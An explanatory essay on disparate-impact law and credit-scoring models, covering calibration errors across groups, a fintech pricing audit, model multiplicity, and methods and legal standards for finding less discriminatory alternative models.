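Lenders have no repayment records of their own for applicants they refused, so they often use "reject inference", which assigns a probable outcome to each one. The simplest methods assume that refused applicants would have repaid like approved ones with similar data. The plaintiffs dispute that very assumption, so it cannot do much to justify the model. Records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders are better evidence, though they exist only for people who borrowed elsewhere.

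The most convincing evidence would come from lending to a random sample of people whom the model would narrowly refuse. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $900, as assumed earlier, a loan with a 12% default risk loses $20 on average. An experiment with 500 such loans would cost the lender about $10,000, a small sum for a company facing a lawsuit. But if a quarter of the borrowers came from group B, the estimate of that group's default rate would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The lender would need a larger experiment to learn whether its model was wrong about group B in particular.

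### Risk estimates that are wrong for one group

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 7% of people with a predicted default risk of 7% default. It can be calibrated for borrowers as a whole but not for each group. Suppose the invented lender's model predicts that 5% of borrowers in group A will default, and 240 of the 4,800 (5%) do. It predicts 7% for group B, but only 42 of the 840 borrowers (also 5%) default.

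If each borrower in group B had a 7% risk, the lender would expect about 59 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 7.4. The actual number is 2.3 standard deviations lower. A difference of that size would arise by chance only about one time in 40, so the model probably overestimates group B's risk.

The usual checks would not reveal the inflated estimates for group B. Across all borrowers, the model predicted a default rate of 5.3%, close to the actual rate of 5.0%. Inflating every estimate in group B by the same proportion does not change how the model ranks those borrowers, so the AUC for that group stays the same. Someone who compared only actual default rates would find 5% in both groups and might conclude that the model treats them alike.

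Coots and colleagues explain why comparing default rates can mislead. A lender might estimate every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approve everyone below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone. Equal default rates can also hide different standards. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because an average includes many people who are far from the threshold, or margin. Skanderson and Ritter recommend checking instead whether people with the same score default equally often, regardless of group.

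Suppose the model overestimates the risk of every applicant in group B by 40%, so that a true risk of 10% appears as 14%. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 10% will then refuse those in group B whose true risk is above about 7.1%. Applicants in group B with a true risk between 7.1% and 10% are refused, while those in group A with the same risk get loans. The lender would find it very hard to justify these refusals, because the loans would have been profitable.

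The lender's best reply is that the evidence comes only from approved borrowers, and the model may be accurate for the riskier applicants the lender refused. The lender could also say that it had no lawful way to correct the estimates if the only remedy was to add race or sex to the model. That might excuse the lender from adding them, but it would not make the estimates accurate.

### The fintech audit

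Coots and colleagues looked for this kind of error in 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. They used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices loans accurately for risk, it should earn about the same return from each group. A higher return from one group suggests its members are paying too much for the risk they pose.

They measured profit by the annualized internal rate of return, the yearly rate at which the borrowers' payments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount the platform lent. If it lent $1,000 and received $1,083 a year later, the return would be 8.3%. The interest rates in the table are annual percentage rates (APRs).

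| Borrowers | Default rate | Average APR | Platform's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The platform earned less from Black borrowers than from the other racial groups, and less from men than from women. Black borrowers and men therefore received relatively good terms for their risk.

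Coots and colleagues considered whether the platform intended these differences. It aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so it should have earned more from them, not less. Black borrowers and men might also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The gaps remained, although the researchers had to extrapolate somewhat from people who had actually borrowed.

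They then examined the risk estimates, using their reconstruction of the platform's score because the platform withheld the original. The reconstruction clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men.

A rebuilt model might have errors that the original lacked. As a check, Coots and colleagues compared borrowers to whom the platform had charged the same APR, since its prices should rise with its estimates of risk. At any given APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones and women less often than men, so the platform's score probably had the same errors. The cause is less clear, but people with identical financial records may differ in ways the records do not show, such as whether relatives can lend them money in a crisis.

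These results create a problem for the three-step test. Women have the better argument at step two, because the model apparently overstated their risk. But they paid almost the same average APR as men, so comparing average prices would show little disparity at step one. Black borrowers could show a disparity at step one, since they paid 0.8 points more than white borrowers, but the platform could answer at step two that they would have paid even more under an accurate model. A woman's claim would depend on persuading the court at step one to compare her with men of the same risk, as Coots and colleagues do when they define discriminatory pricing.

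The audit covers one company, and it estimates race and sex with a proxy method, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. It also tests prices but not approvals, so a platform that refused minority applicants at random but priced everyone else's loans correctly would pass. But Coots and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 that found errors in the same directions. In one, consumer credit scores underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, and in the other, scores overestimated the risk of women in the subprime market. Skanderson and Ritter had already noted older studies in which minority borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same score, at least in some score ranges.

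### Credit files that contain less information

Even a calibrated model can be much less informative about one group than another. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores were noisier measures of default risk for historically underserved groups, mainly because these groups' credit files contained less useful information rather than because the model left out protected characteristics. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals for disadvantaged groups.

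Noise alone can create a disparity. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, 11 of whom would default. Group A's files are detailed enough to separate 80 people with a 5% risk from 20 with a 35% risk. Group B's files are nearly empty, so the model assigns all 100 people the average risk of 11%. A lender that rejects anyone with a risk above 10% would approve 80 people from group A and nobody from group B, even though the groups are equally creditworthy and every estimate is calibrated.

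Sparse files may lower approval rates for Black applicants, but more recent work on calibration points to an opposing effect, because scores that underestimate these applicants' risk raise their approval rates. The audit by Coots and colleagues did not test approvals, so it could not measure the effect of sparse files. A lender that collected better information might correct both errors, with an uncertain effect on the overall gap.

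A model is also harder to challenge at step two for noise than for miscalibration. The lender in the example made the best predictions its data allowed, and lending to everyone in group B would have lost it money. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) would still treat a model as unjustified if a reasonable search could have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. Under the usual order of proof, group B's applicants would instead have to show at step three that the lender could have used other information, such as rent payment records, to find the reliable borrowers among them.

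## Step three: what counts as a less discriminatory model

Plaintiffs do not always need new information to propose an alternative. They can also train a different model on the records the lender already has. Suppose the invented lender has proved that its score predicts default, and the plaintiffs' statistician responds with this rival:

| | Current model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) |
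| Approved in group B | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
| All loans | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| AIR | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Defaults | 282 (5.0%) | 288 (5.1%) |

The rival model produces the same number of loans, but 120 more of them go to group B and six more end in default. The plaintiffs call it a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). The lender replies that a model with more defaults does not meet the lender's need as well.

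### Why learned models have rivals

Plaintiffs have often struggled to produce a convincing alternative. Courts reject hypothetical ones, and Black and colleagues note that evidence is especially hard to find when the alternative is an entirely different choice, such as building a housing development somewhere else. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma requirement, but someone would have had to devise another way of choosing workers and find out how well it worked. Alternatives to a learned model are easier to test, because the same data could have produced many other models, and anyone with the lender's records can run one of them on those records and count the approvals.

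Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate but treat individuals or groups differently. Black and colleagues illustrate it with ten people. A model with a 10% error rate is wrong about one of them, so ten equally accurate models can each be wrong about a different person. With 1,000 people and 100 errors, the number of different sets of people the model could be wrong about has 140 digits.

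Two models can be equally accurate, but one can be worse for a group because of how its errors are distributed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 in each group would repay. The first model wrongly refuses 5 reliable men and 15 reliable women, and wrongly approves 15 men and 5 women who will default. It therefore approves 90 men and 70 women. The second model wrongly refuses 10 reliable applicants and wrongly approves 10 who will default in each group, so it approves 80 men and 80 women. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, and both make 160 loans, of which 20 default, so the lender has no financial reason to prefer either.

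Developers produce different models through ordinary decisions about which features to include, how to divide the records between training and testing, or how many times the program goes through the data. Even a logistic regression changes if the lender fits it to a different sample. Black and colleagues describe an experiment with a criminal risk tool in which researchers found models with over 10% less racial disparity than the original and accuracy within 1% of it. A developer who never measures disparity is unlikely to find such a model.

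Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists when a model has a disparate impact. This is plausible for a model with thousands of features and a high error rate, but it does not follow from the number of possible arrangements of decisions across applicants. A lender could not produce most of these arrangements with any rule, because a model can only distinguish people whose features differ.

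The invented town is an extreme case. Its lender can tell applicants apart only by employer. It approves the 200 warehouse and car plant workers and expects 8 of them to default. It could instead approve the 100 women and 100 men who work in the north, but it would then expect 12 defaults. Any other rule that makes 200 loans and narrows the gap also adds defaults, so multiplicity does not help the women there.

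### How much an alternative may cost

In the old Regulation B phrase "reasonably be achieved as well", the words "as well" suggest that a rival model has to match the current one, while "reasonably" suggests some leeway. If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, as before, it earns $282,000 with the current model and $276,000 with the rival. Each extra default costs the lender $1,000, which is the $900 loss plus the $100 it would have earned from someone who repaid.

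On the strictest view, a loss of $6,000 (2.1% of profit) disqualifies the rival model. A court could adopt this view by reading "equally effective", the standard in *Wards Cove*, literally. Two models almost never perform identically, so plaintiffs would then need one that was better for both the lender and group B. Courts in employment cases have since split between "equally" and "comparably" effective. Black and colleagues prefer "comparably" because Congress rejected the reasoning of *Wards Cove*.

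HUD tried a standard between these in its 2020 housing rule. Plaintiffs had to prove that an alternative would serve the defendant's interest in an "equally effective manner without imposing materially greater costs" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD Finalizes New Disparate Impact Regulation*, 2020). The rule also had a separate defense for practices that predict an outcome, which failed if plaintiffs could show an alternative with the same outcome and no materially greater cost, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD issues final rule revising its Fair Housing Act disparate impact standards* (2020).

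Commenters feared that the rule would protect any profitable policy unless plaintiffs could find an alternative that made almost as much money. HUD answered in the Federal Register that profit was a valid interest, but that a defendant could not avoid liability by pointing to an "immaterial decrease in profits" under the alternative. It declined to define "material" and left courts free to consider how much harm the disparity was causing.

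Whether $6,000 is material depends partly on the lender's margins. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that three good accounts offset one default, whereas the invented lender needs nine. If the lender matched that rule, losing $300 per default instead of $900, the same rival model would reduce its profit by only 0.5%.

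The 2020 rule never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it as probably arbitrary, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA 2021). HUD (2023) then restored its 2013 rule, under which an alternative only has to be able to serve the defendant's interests. In 2013, HUD had rejected a requirement that alternatives be "equally effective" because housing law covers many practices that are "not readily quantifiable".

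That reason does not fit credit scores, because both sides can count loans and defaults. A mortgage lender might therefore argue for a stricter comparison between models. But the rule makes no exception for practices that are easy to measure, so the rival model would probably qualify. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing the regulation altogether.

Other authorities also expect defendants to accept an alternative that serves them somewhat less well. The court in *Lorillard* thought an employer might have to accept additional administrative expenses. A lender could distinguish that case, because processing more paperwork is different from making worse predictions. A closer example comes from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2021, the agency considered an underwriting model with a factor that greatly reduced approvals of Black borrowers but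 only marginally improved the prediction of risk. It concluded that keeping the factor would be a violation, because the model without it was a less discriminatory alternative.

In 1971 the federal employment agency suggested a sliding scale, in which the larger the disparate impact, the more expense an employer must accept. This seems the most sensible approach for credit models, although it gives lenders little certainty. The rival model's $6,000 pays for 120 more loans to group B, or $50 each. If it had paid for only five more loans, the plaintiffs would have a much weaker case.

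### Equal accuracy and unequal profit

Researchers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of people a model classifies correctly. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if their accuracy differs by too little to matter to the organisation using them. They use accuracy as a placeholder for whatever measure suits the context, but the choice of measure can determine the outcome of a case. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people apply for loans and 900 of them would repay.

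| Model | Reliable applicants refused | Defaulters approved | Accuracy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60 | 40 | 90% | $48,000 |
| Alternative | 20 | 80 | 90% | $16,000 |
| Approve everyone | 0 | 100 | 90% | $0 |

Each model makes 100 errors, but approving a defaulter costs the lender nine times as much as refusing a reliable applicant. If an alternative model only had to be equally accurate, plaintiffs could win by proposing that the lender approve everyone, which would eliminate the disparity but also the lender's profit.

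Two models with equal AUC can produce different profits, because AUC measures the whole ranking, while profit depends only on the people the lender approves. Suppose six people apply and the lender approves the two with the best scores. From best score to worst, one model ranks them repay, default, repay, repay, default, default. Another ranks them repay, repay, default, default, repay, default. Both models correctly order seven of the nine pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, for an AUC of 0.78. With the first model, the lender approves one repayer and one defaulter and loses $800. With the second, it approves two repayers and earns $200.

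Comparing profits directly avoids these problems but creates others. Plaintiffs would depend on the lender's own account of what a default costs. Profit may also include revenue that a court would not accept as a justification, such as late fees.

Gillis and colleagues propose a condition that does not require anyone to know the lender's costs. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reliable applicants the model refuses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of future defaulters it approves. An alternative qualifies only if neither rate is higher than under the current model. The reason is clear from the formula for profit:

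profit = R × n₊ × (1 − FNR) − L × n₋ × FPR

If neither error rate rises, the lender's profit cannot fall, whatever the gain on a repaid loan or the loss on a default. This assumes that every repaid loan brings the same gain and every default the same loss. Gillis and colleagues present this condition for a simple lending task.

The condition can also exclude models that a lender should prefer. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a model that refused 40 reliable people and approved 41 defaulters would earn $49,100, more than the current model. It would still fail the condition because it approves one more defaulter than the current model does.

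The plaintiffs' rival model also fails. It makes as many loans as the current model with six more defaults, so it must also refuse six more people who would have repaid. These 12 extra errors among 10,000 applicants lower its accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. Gillis and colleagues allow some slack in both rates, half a percentage point in some of their tests. With that much slack, the rival would pass if at least 1,200 of the 10,000 applicants would default. The lender cannot check this without repayment records for the people it refused.

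The figure of 288 defaults is partly a forecast for the same reason. The rival model approves at least 120 members of group B whom the current model refused. If the best estimate is that 16 of them would default, the actual number could easily be 12 or 20 by chance. A projected difference of six defaults is therefore too small to show which model is better. If the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, this uncertainty favors the lender.

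### Why past records are not enough

More data would make the forecast more precise, but Laufer and colleagues show that measurements on existing records cannot settle the comparison by themselves. A court might naturally measure a rival's accuracy on past loans, for which it knows the outcomes, and its disparity on recent applicants, who are the people affected. Suppose the plaintiffs propose the following rule:

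1. If someone's features match those of a past borrower who repaid, approve them. If they match those of a past borrower who defaulted, refuse them.
2. If someone's features match those of a recent applicant, approve them.

If no two people have identical features, this rule is perfectly accurate on the past loans and has zero disparity among the recent applicants. The plaintiffs could also have it approve the same fraction of each group, perhaps 56.4%, to keep the number of loans unchanged.

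No sensible judge would accept the rule, because it only memorizes names in another form and has learned nothing about credit risk. But no measurement on those two datasets would exclude it. A court also cannot simply ban models that memorize, because some standard methods do too. A nearest-neighbor model predicts that an applicant will do whatever the most similar past borrower did. Each past borrower is most similar to himself, so the model is perfectly accurate on the records used to train it. A large enough neural network can also be perfectly accurate on its training records.

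Developers deal with this by testing a model on held-out records. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no such records, because the plaintiffs can study all the data before they choose a rival model. A judge could perhaps ask a neutral expert to withhold some loans until the plaintiffs had committed to a model. But the lender may already have used the withheld loans to choose its own model, which would make that model look better than it is.

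Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by its projected performance, meaning how well the model should do on new applicants. A court must be able to reasonably project that the alternative will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in approval rates. The researchers think this requires a judgment about reasonableness as well as a calculation.

If both models are the same kind, such as two boosted-tree models of similar size, a court can usually rely on their measured performance. The comparison is harder if the lender uses a logistic regression and the plaintiffs offer a complex neural network. The network may do better on every existing record because it has fitted chance patterns in the data. Simpler models tend to carry over better to new people, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that some very large models do too. Laufer and colleagues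 would leave such comparisons to the facts of each case.

A court must also decide which data to base the projection on. Suppose the lender tested two models before launch, could not tell them apart, and picked one arbitrarily. Two years later, data on actual applicants suggest that the other model would have had a smaller disparity. If the plaintiffs can use those data, they can fault the lender for something it had no way of knowing.

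Laufer and colleagues think a court deciding whether the lender did wrong should use only the data available before launch, while a court trying to prevent future harm should use all available data. They do not resolve the conflict between these aims. One possible answer is to use only the pre-launch data when deciding damages, and all available data when deciding whether to order the lender to change its model. The refused applicants might then get no money, even if the lender had to adopt the rival model.

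### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

A lender might argue that no search for alternatives could succeed, because reducing a disparity always reduces accuracy. This is true of a perfect model if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 90% of the invented lender's applicants in group A would repay and 85% in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the 8,900 people who would repay and earn $890,000, and the groups' approval rates would differ by five percentage points. It could close the gap by refusing 400 applicants from A who would repay, which would cost $40,000, or by approving 100 applicants from B who would default, which would cost $90,000. The most it could earn without a gap is therefore $850,000.

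The actual model earns only $282,000. Some rule with no disparity could therefore earn at least as much. Laufer and colleagues prove this in general, using "utility" in place of profit:

utility = (1 − FNR) − λ × FPR

Here λ sets how much it matters to avoid approving defaulters. If group A repays more often and the lender can make some decisions at random, a rule with equal approval rates and no loss of utility exists exactly when the current model's utility is no higher than

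U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λ × n_B/n₋) × (r_A − r_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants and r_A and r_B the groups' repayment rates. With λ chosen to match the lender's profits (about 1.11), U* is 0.955 and the current model's utility is 0.317. Even above U*, a lender can often reduce the disparity without eliminating it. On the two public datasets that Laufer and colleagues examined, the limit mattered only at unrealistically high accuracy.

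The theorem covers every possible set of decisions, including those that require knowing in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues do not claim that a model that makes such decisions is always available or easy to find, and they show that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. They refute the general argument that a trade-off is inevitable. A lender can still argue that its own features leave no room for improvement, as the lender in the invented town could, but it would need evidence about its own data.

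### What "less discriminatory" measures

Black et al. and Laufer et al. both measure disparity by approval rates, as disparate impact cases usually do. The rival is clearly less discriminatory on that basis, because the gap falls from 18 points to 10.5 and the ratio of B's refusal rate to A's falls from 1.45 to 1.25. The gap and the ratio can give conflicting results when an alternative changes the number of approvals, as they did when the lender moved its threshold. Commenters on the 2020 housing rule asked HUD how to treat such cases, but HUD left them to the courts.

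A more basic disagreement is whether approval rates are the right thing to compare. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) describes a hypothetical scoring tool that has no data on many members of one group and decides their applications by a weighted coin flip. This can equalize the groups' approval rates, even though the tool never assesses those applicants.

The lender with nearly empty files on group B could do something similar. It approved 80 of 100 people in group A and nobody in group B, although the same number in each group, 11, would default. If it approved 80 members of B at random, its AIR would be 1.00. But it would lend to 80% of B's future defaulters and only 36% of A's, and a default can damage a borrower's finances for years. Caro and Nelson call such differences in error rates "differential accuracy". They point out that when groups repay at different rates, a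 lender can equalize approvals only by making its error rates unequal.

The next table shows two models that are equally good for the lender. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 900 of them would repay in group A and 800 in group B.

| | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants approved | 810 (90%) | 720 (90%) | 785 (87%) | 745 (93%) |
| Future defaulters approved | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 10 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
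| All approved | 830 (83%) | 760 (76%) | 795 (79.5%) | 795 (79.5%) |

Both models make 1,590 loans, of which 60 default. If the lender uses Model 1, plaintiffs from group B can offer Model 2, which eliminates the gap in approval rates without changing the number of loans or defaults. The lender can reply that Model 1 gives a reliable applicant the same chance of approval in either group, while Model 2 does not.

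Caro and Nelson would have a regulator weigh the two kinds of disparity in a single constraint:

α × nonparity + β × inaccuracy ≤ A + γ × performance

Nonparity is the gap between the groups' approval rates. Inaccuracy is the gap between their false negative rates plus the gap between their false positive rates. Performance is higher when a model classifies more people correctly overall, A is a fixed allowance, and the regulator chooses all the weights. Model 1 has nonparity of 0.07 and no inaccuracy, while Model 2 has no nonparity and inaccuracy of about 0.21. Model 2 is preferable only if the regulator gives nonparity at least about three times as much weight as inaccuracy.

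Caro and Nelson's best legal argument comes from ECOA's stated purpose of making credit equally available to "credit-worthy" customers, which fits a comparison among people who would repay. But they doubt that a private plaintiff could sue over unequal error rates alone, because courts want proof of a concrete injury and nobody can tell which individuals the errors harmed. Caro and Nelson therefore rely on regulators. The CFPB, their main candidate, now denies that ECOA covers disparate impact, so it is unlikely to set the weights. A court that followed existing cases would probably compare approval rates and treat Model 2 as less discriminatory.

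Black and colleagues also warn that a model may narrow the gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants but widen the one between white and Hispanic applicants, or reduce a racial disparity while making outcomes worse for women. Suppose a second rival has the same results for groups A and B as the first, but gives more weight to time in the current job, which counts against women who have taken career breaks. Half of the lender's 10,000 applicants are women. The current model approves 56.4% of both sexes, while this rival approves 50.4% of women and 62.4% of men.

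Gillis and colleagues allow an auditor to summarize several gaps by the largest one or by an average. The rival model reduces the largest gap from 18 points, between A and B, to 12 points, between men and women, but it raises the simple average of the racial and gender gaps from 9 points to 11.25. Whether the rival looks better or worse therefore depends on which summary the auditor uses. If the lender adopted the rival to settle with group B, a woman it refused could sue in turn and offer the old model as her less discriminatory alternative.

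## How to search for a less discriminatory model and when to stop

The plaintiffs' rival model narrowed the invented lender's gap in approval rates from 18 percentage points to 10.5, but their statistician had to find it among all the models that could be built from the lender's records. Some search methods need only the software a lender already uses. The most powerful methods can sometimes prove that no better model of a particular kind exists for a particular set of records.

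### Removing or replacing a feature

In the simplest search, an analyst removes one feature at a time from a trained model, retrains it, and records how much the accuracy and the approval gap change. This identifies features that add a lot of disparity but little accuracy. Replacing a feature sometimes works better than removing it. For example, gross income can count against elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax rates, so Gillis and colleagues mention a measure that accounts for the extra value of untaxed income.

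Removing one feature at a time can miss good alternatives when features overlap, as utilization and total card debt do. The analyst can try combinations of features instead, as an independent monitor did with the online lender Upstart's model. But every extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 15 features allow 32,767 models and 50 allow more than a quadrillion.

### Training the same model many times

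Chance plays a part in training most models. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. An analyst can produce different versions of a model by changing the random seed (the number that determines the random choices), drawing a new sample of the training records, or altering settings such as the depth of the trees. The analyst then discards the inaccurate versions and, from the rest, keeps the one with the smallest approval gap between groups. The analyst needs data on applicants' groups to compare the versions, but not to train them.

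Laufer and colleagues tested how much this achieves. They trained 10,000 versions of each kind of model, drew 100 versions at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and tested that version on separate records. The table compares the chosen version with the average of the 100. The data are census records from the Adult dataset, used to predict who earns over $50,000. Utility is the share of high earners the model selects minus the share of low earners it selects, multiplied by a weight.

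| Kind of model | What varied | Change in selection gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 points |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +1.2 points |

The random forests improved on both measures, while the logistic regression lost some utility. On a German dataset of only 1,000 credit records, none of the searches reduced the gap significantly. The chosen version had the smallest gap on the test records in 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, about the same as picking at random from 100 versions. Even on the Adult data, the search picked the best version in only 30% to 73% of trials. A careful lender will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory than the one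 it chose.

A larger experiment found more variation. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained about four million models on samples of 3,000 records. The gap in selection rates between white and nonwhite people often varied by about 20 percentage points from the model with the smallest gap to the one with the largest, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five points. The main exception was random forests on New York mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points. Hays and colleagues expect less variation at a real lender, which may have hundreds of thousands of records or more.

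Little of this evidence concerns repayment. The Adult dataset records income, and the mortgage data record whether a lender made the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. A model that is accurate on the mortgage data is therefore good at predicting past lenders' decisions. These experiments show that retraining can change a disparity, but they provide little evidence of what the change would cost a lender.

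An analyst can also change the kind of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing several families of models before tuning any one of them. They call this a horizontal search and applied it to mortgage data from 2021. They present it as an option that needs few resources, for organisations that cannot experiment extensively.

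### Penalties and adversaries

Retraining finds a fairer model only by luck. An analyst can aim for one by changing what the fitting program minimises:

prediction error + λ × disparity

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ trades more accuracy for less disparity. The analyst supplies training records that include each person's group and trains one model for each value of λ to show the trade-off between accuracy and disparity. The finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input, although using that information in training raises a separate legal question.

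Another technique is to train two models against each other. One predicts default, and the other, called the adversary, predicts each person's group from the first model's output. Training penalises the first model whenever the adversary predicts well, which pushes it towards scores that contain little information about group membership. A weak adversary may fail to detect group information that remains in the scores.

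The National Fair Housing Alliance used a related technique, distribution matching, on mortgage models. Samad and colleagues report that it reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20% without making the system less accurate. A 13% reduction would narrow the invented lender's gap from 18 points to just under 16, a much smaller reduction than the plaintiffs' rival model achieved.

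These methods usually penalise an approximation of the approval gap, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. Fitting programs often improve a model through tiny adjustments, most of which move no applicant across the approval threshold. The approval gap then stays the same and cannot guide the next adjustment, whereas a smoother measure can change with each one.

The approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% predicted chance of repaying. Half of group A have a predicted chance of 95% and the other half 83%, while everyone in group B has 89%. Both groups average 89%, so the penalty is zero, but the lender approves half of group A and nobody in group B. Gillis and colleagues warn that an auditor who relies on an approximation may wrongly conclude that a lender could not have reduced its disparity.

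Some methods return a collection of models and choose one at random for each application. Gillis and colleagues doubt that a lender could use such a system, because a refused applicant could keep applying until a more favorable model came up.

### The integer program

Gillis and colleagues avoid the approximation by counting a model's actual mistakes. Their method needs a set of records with each person's features, outcome and group, and the lender's two error rates on those records, but not the lender's model. It searches only linear models, which approve an applicant if a weighted sum of the features is high enough. These include logistic regression with a fixed threshold but not boosted trees.

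The method solves this problem:

minimise disparity(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

Here f is the alternative model, and FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the false negative and false positive rates of the lender's model. The slack, ε₁ and ε₂, is zero unless the auditor allows the alternative to be slightly worse. For each person, the program has a variable that equals 1 if f makes the wrong decision and 0 if it makes the right one. The program adds these up to get the error rates and the disparity. It is called an integer program because these variables must be whole numbers.

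Standard software searches for the least discriminatory linear model by "branch and bound". The solver divides the possible models into sets, such as those that wrongly refuse a particular applicant and those that do not. For each set, it calculates a lower bound on the disparity. If the best model so far has a disparity of three points and a set's lower bound is four, the solver discards that set without examining its members. It continues until no remaining set could contain a better model, or until time runs out. The auditor gets the best model found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model that meets the conditions. If the model's disparity equals that bound, it is the least discriminatory of its kind on those records.

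Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three public datasets and two kinds of original model, logistic regression and random forests. They tested each combination under normal conditions, after the lender had tightened its standards, and in a market where fewer people repay. They trained the original model on 60% of the records, ran the integer program on another 20%, and tested both models on the rest. They measured disparity as the gap between the groups' false negative rates, not their approval rates.

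The program found an alternative in all 18 audits and proved it optimal in 14, often within minutes. It reached the one-hour time limit in the other four. But this success is partly due to how the audits were set up. When the original model is a logistic regression, the search includes that model, so the result cannot be worse on the audit records. The program also chooses its weights using those records, while the original model was trained on different ones.

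The test records give a fairer comparison. The table shows results for logistic regression under normal conditions, with the original model's figure first and the alternative's second.

| Dataset | Disparity, audit records | Disparity, test records | Reliable people refused, test | Defaulters approved, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (10,459 people) | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
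| German credit (1,000) | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

On the FICO data, the alternative removed more than three-quarters of the disparity, and each error rate rose by about one percentage point. That might be a good trade-off, depending on how much extra error a court would accept. However, the disparity was between people with thin and thick credit files. File thickness is not a protected characteristic, although lenders' internal audits sometimes use it as a stand-in for one.

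The German result shows what can go wrong with a small sample. The audit set had only 200 people and 56 features, and the program found weights that refused no reliable applicant at all, so there was no disparity. On new records, the same model approved 62.3% of defaulters, nearly twice as many as the original. (The error columns for the Adult data refer to high earners the model missed and low earners it selected.)

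In 15 of the 18 audits, the disparity was still smaller on the test records. But the alternative model also approved a larger share of defaulters in 15 audits, and it matched or beat the original on both error rates in only two. Gillis and colleagues intended those two conditions to protect the lender's profit, but they mostly did not hold for new applicants. A plaintiff could use the program to find a promising alternative, but would need fresh data to show that it served the lender as well as the original did.

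### Whether a lender can prove that no alternative exists

A lender could use the same program in its defense. If the lower bound is close to the lender's current disparity, or if no linear model meets the conditions, the lender has shown that a linear alternative would not help, which Gillis and colleagues call refutation. They treat their German audits of random forests as refutations because no linear model matched both of the original's error rates without slack.

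The proof holds only for linear models using those features, records and measures of disparity. A boosted-tree model, or a linear one with another feature, might do better. Gillis and colleagues also warn that a dishonest lender could choose a measure of disparity by which no alternative looks less discriminatory.

The search is harder when the model doesn't have to be linear. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into types, each with its own combination of features, and must approve either everyone of a type or no one. Each approved type changes the lender's profit and the approval gap. The lender wants to know whether another selection would earn at least as much as the current one with a smaller gap. The four employers in the invented town give only 16 possible selections, few enough to check by hand, but 50 types would give more than a quadrillion.

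Laufer and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, even for a lender that knows exactly how likely each type is to repay. They showed that a fast method for solving every version of the lender's problem would also quickly solve every subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

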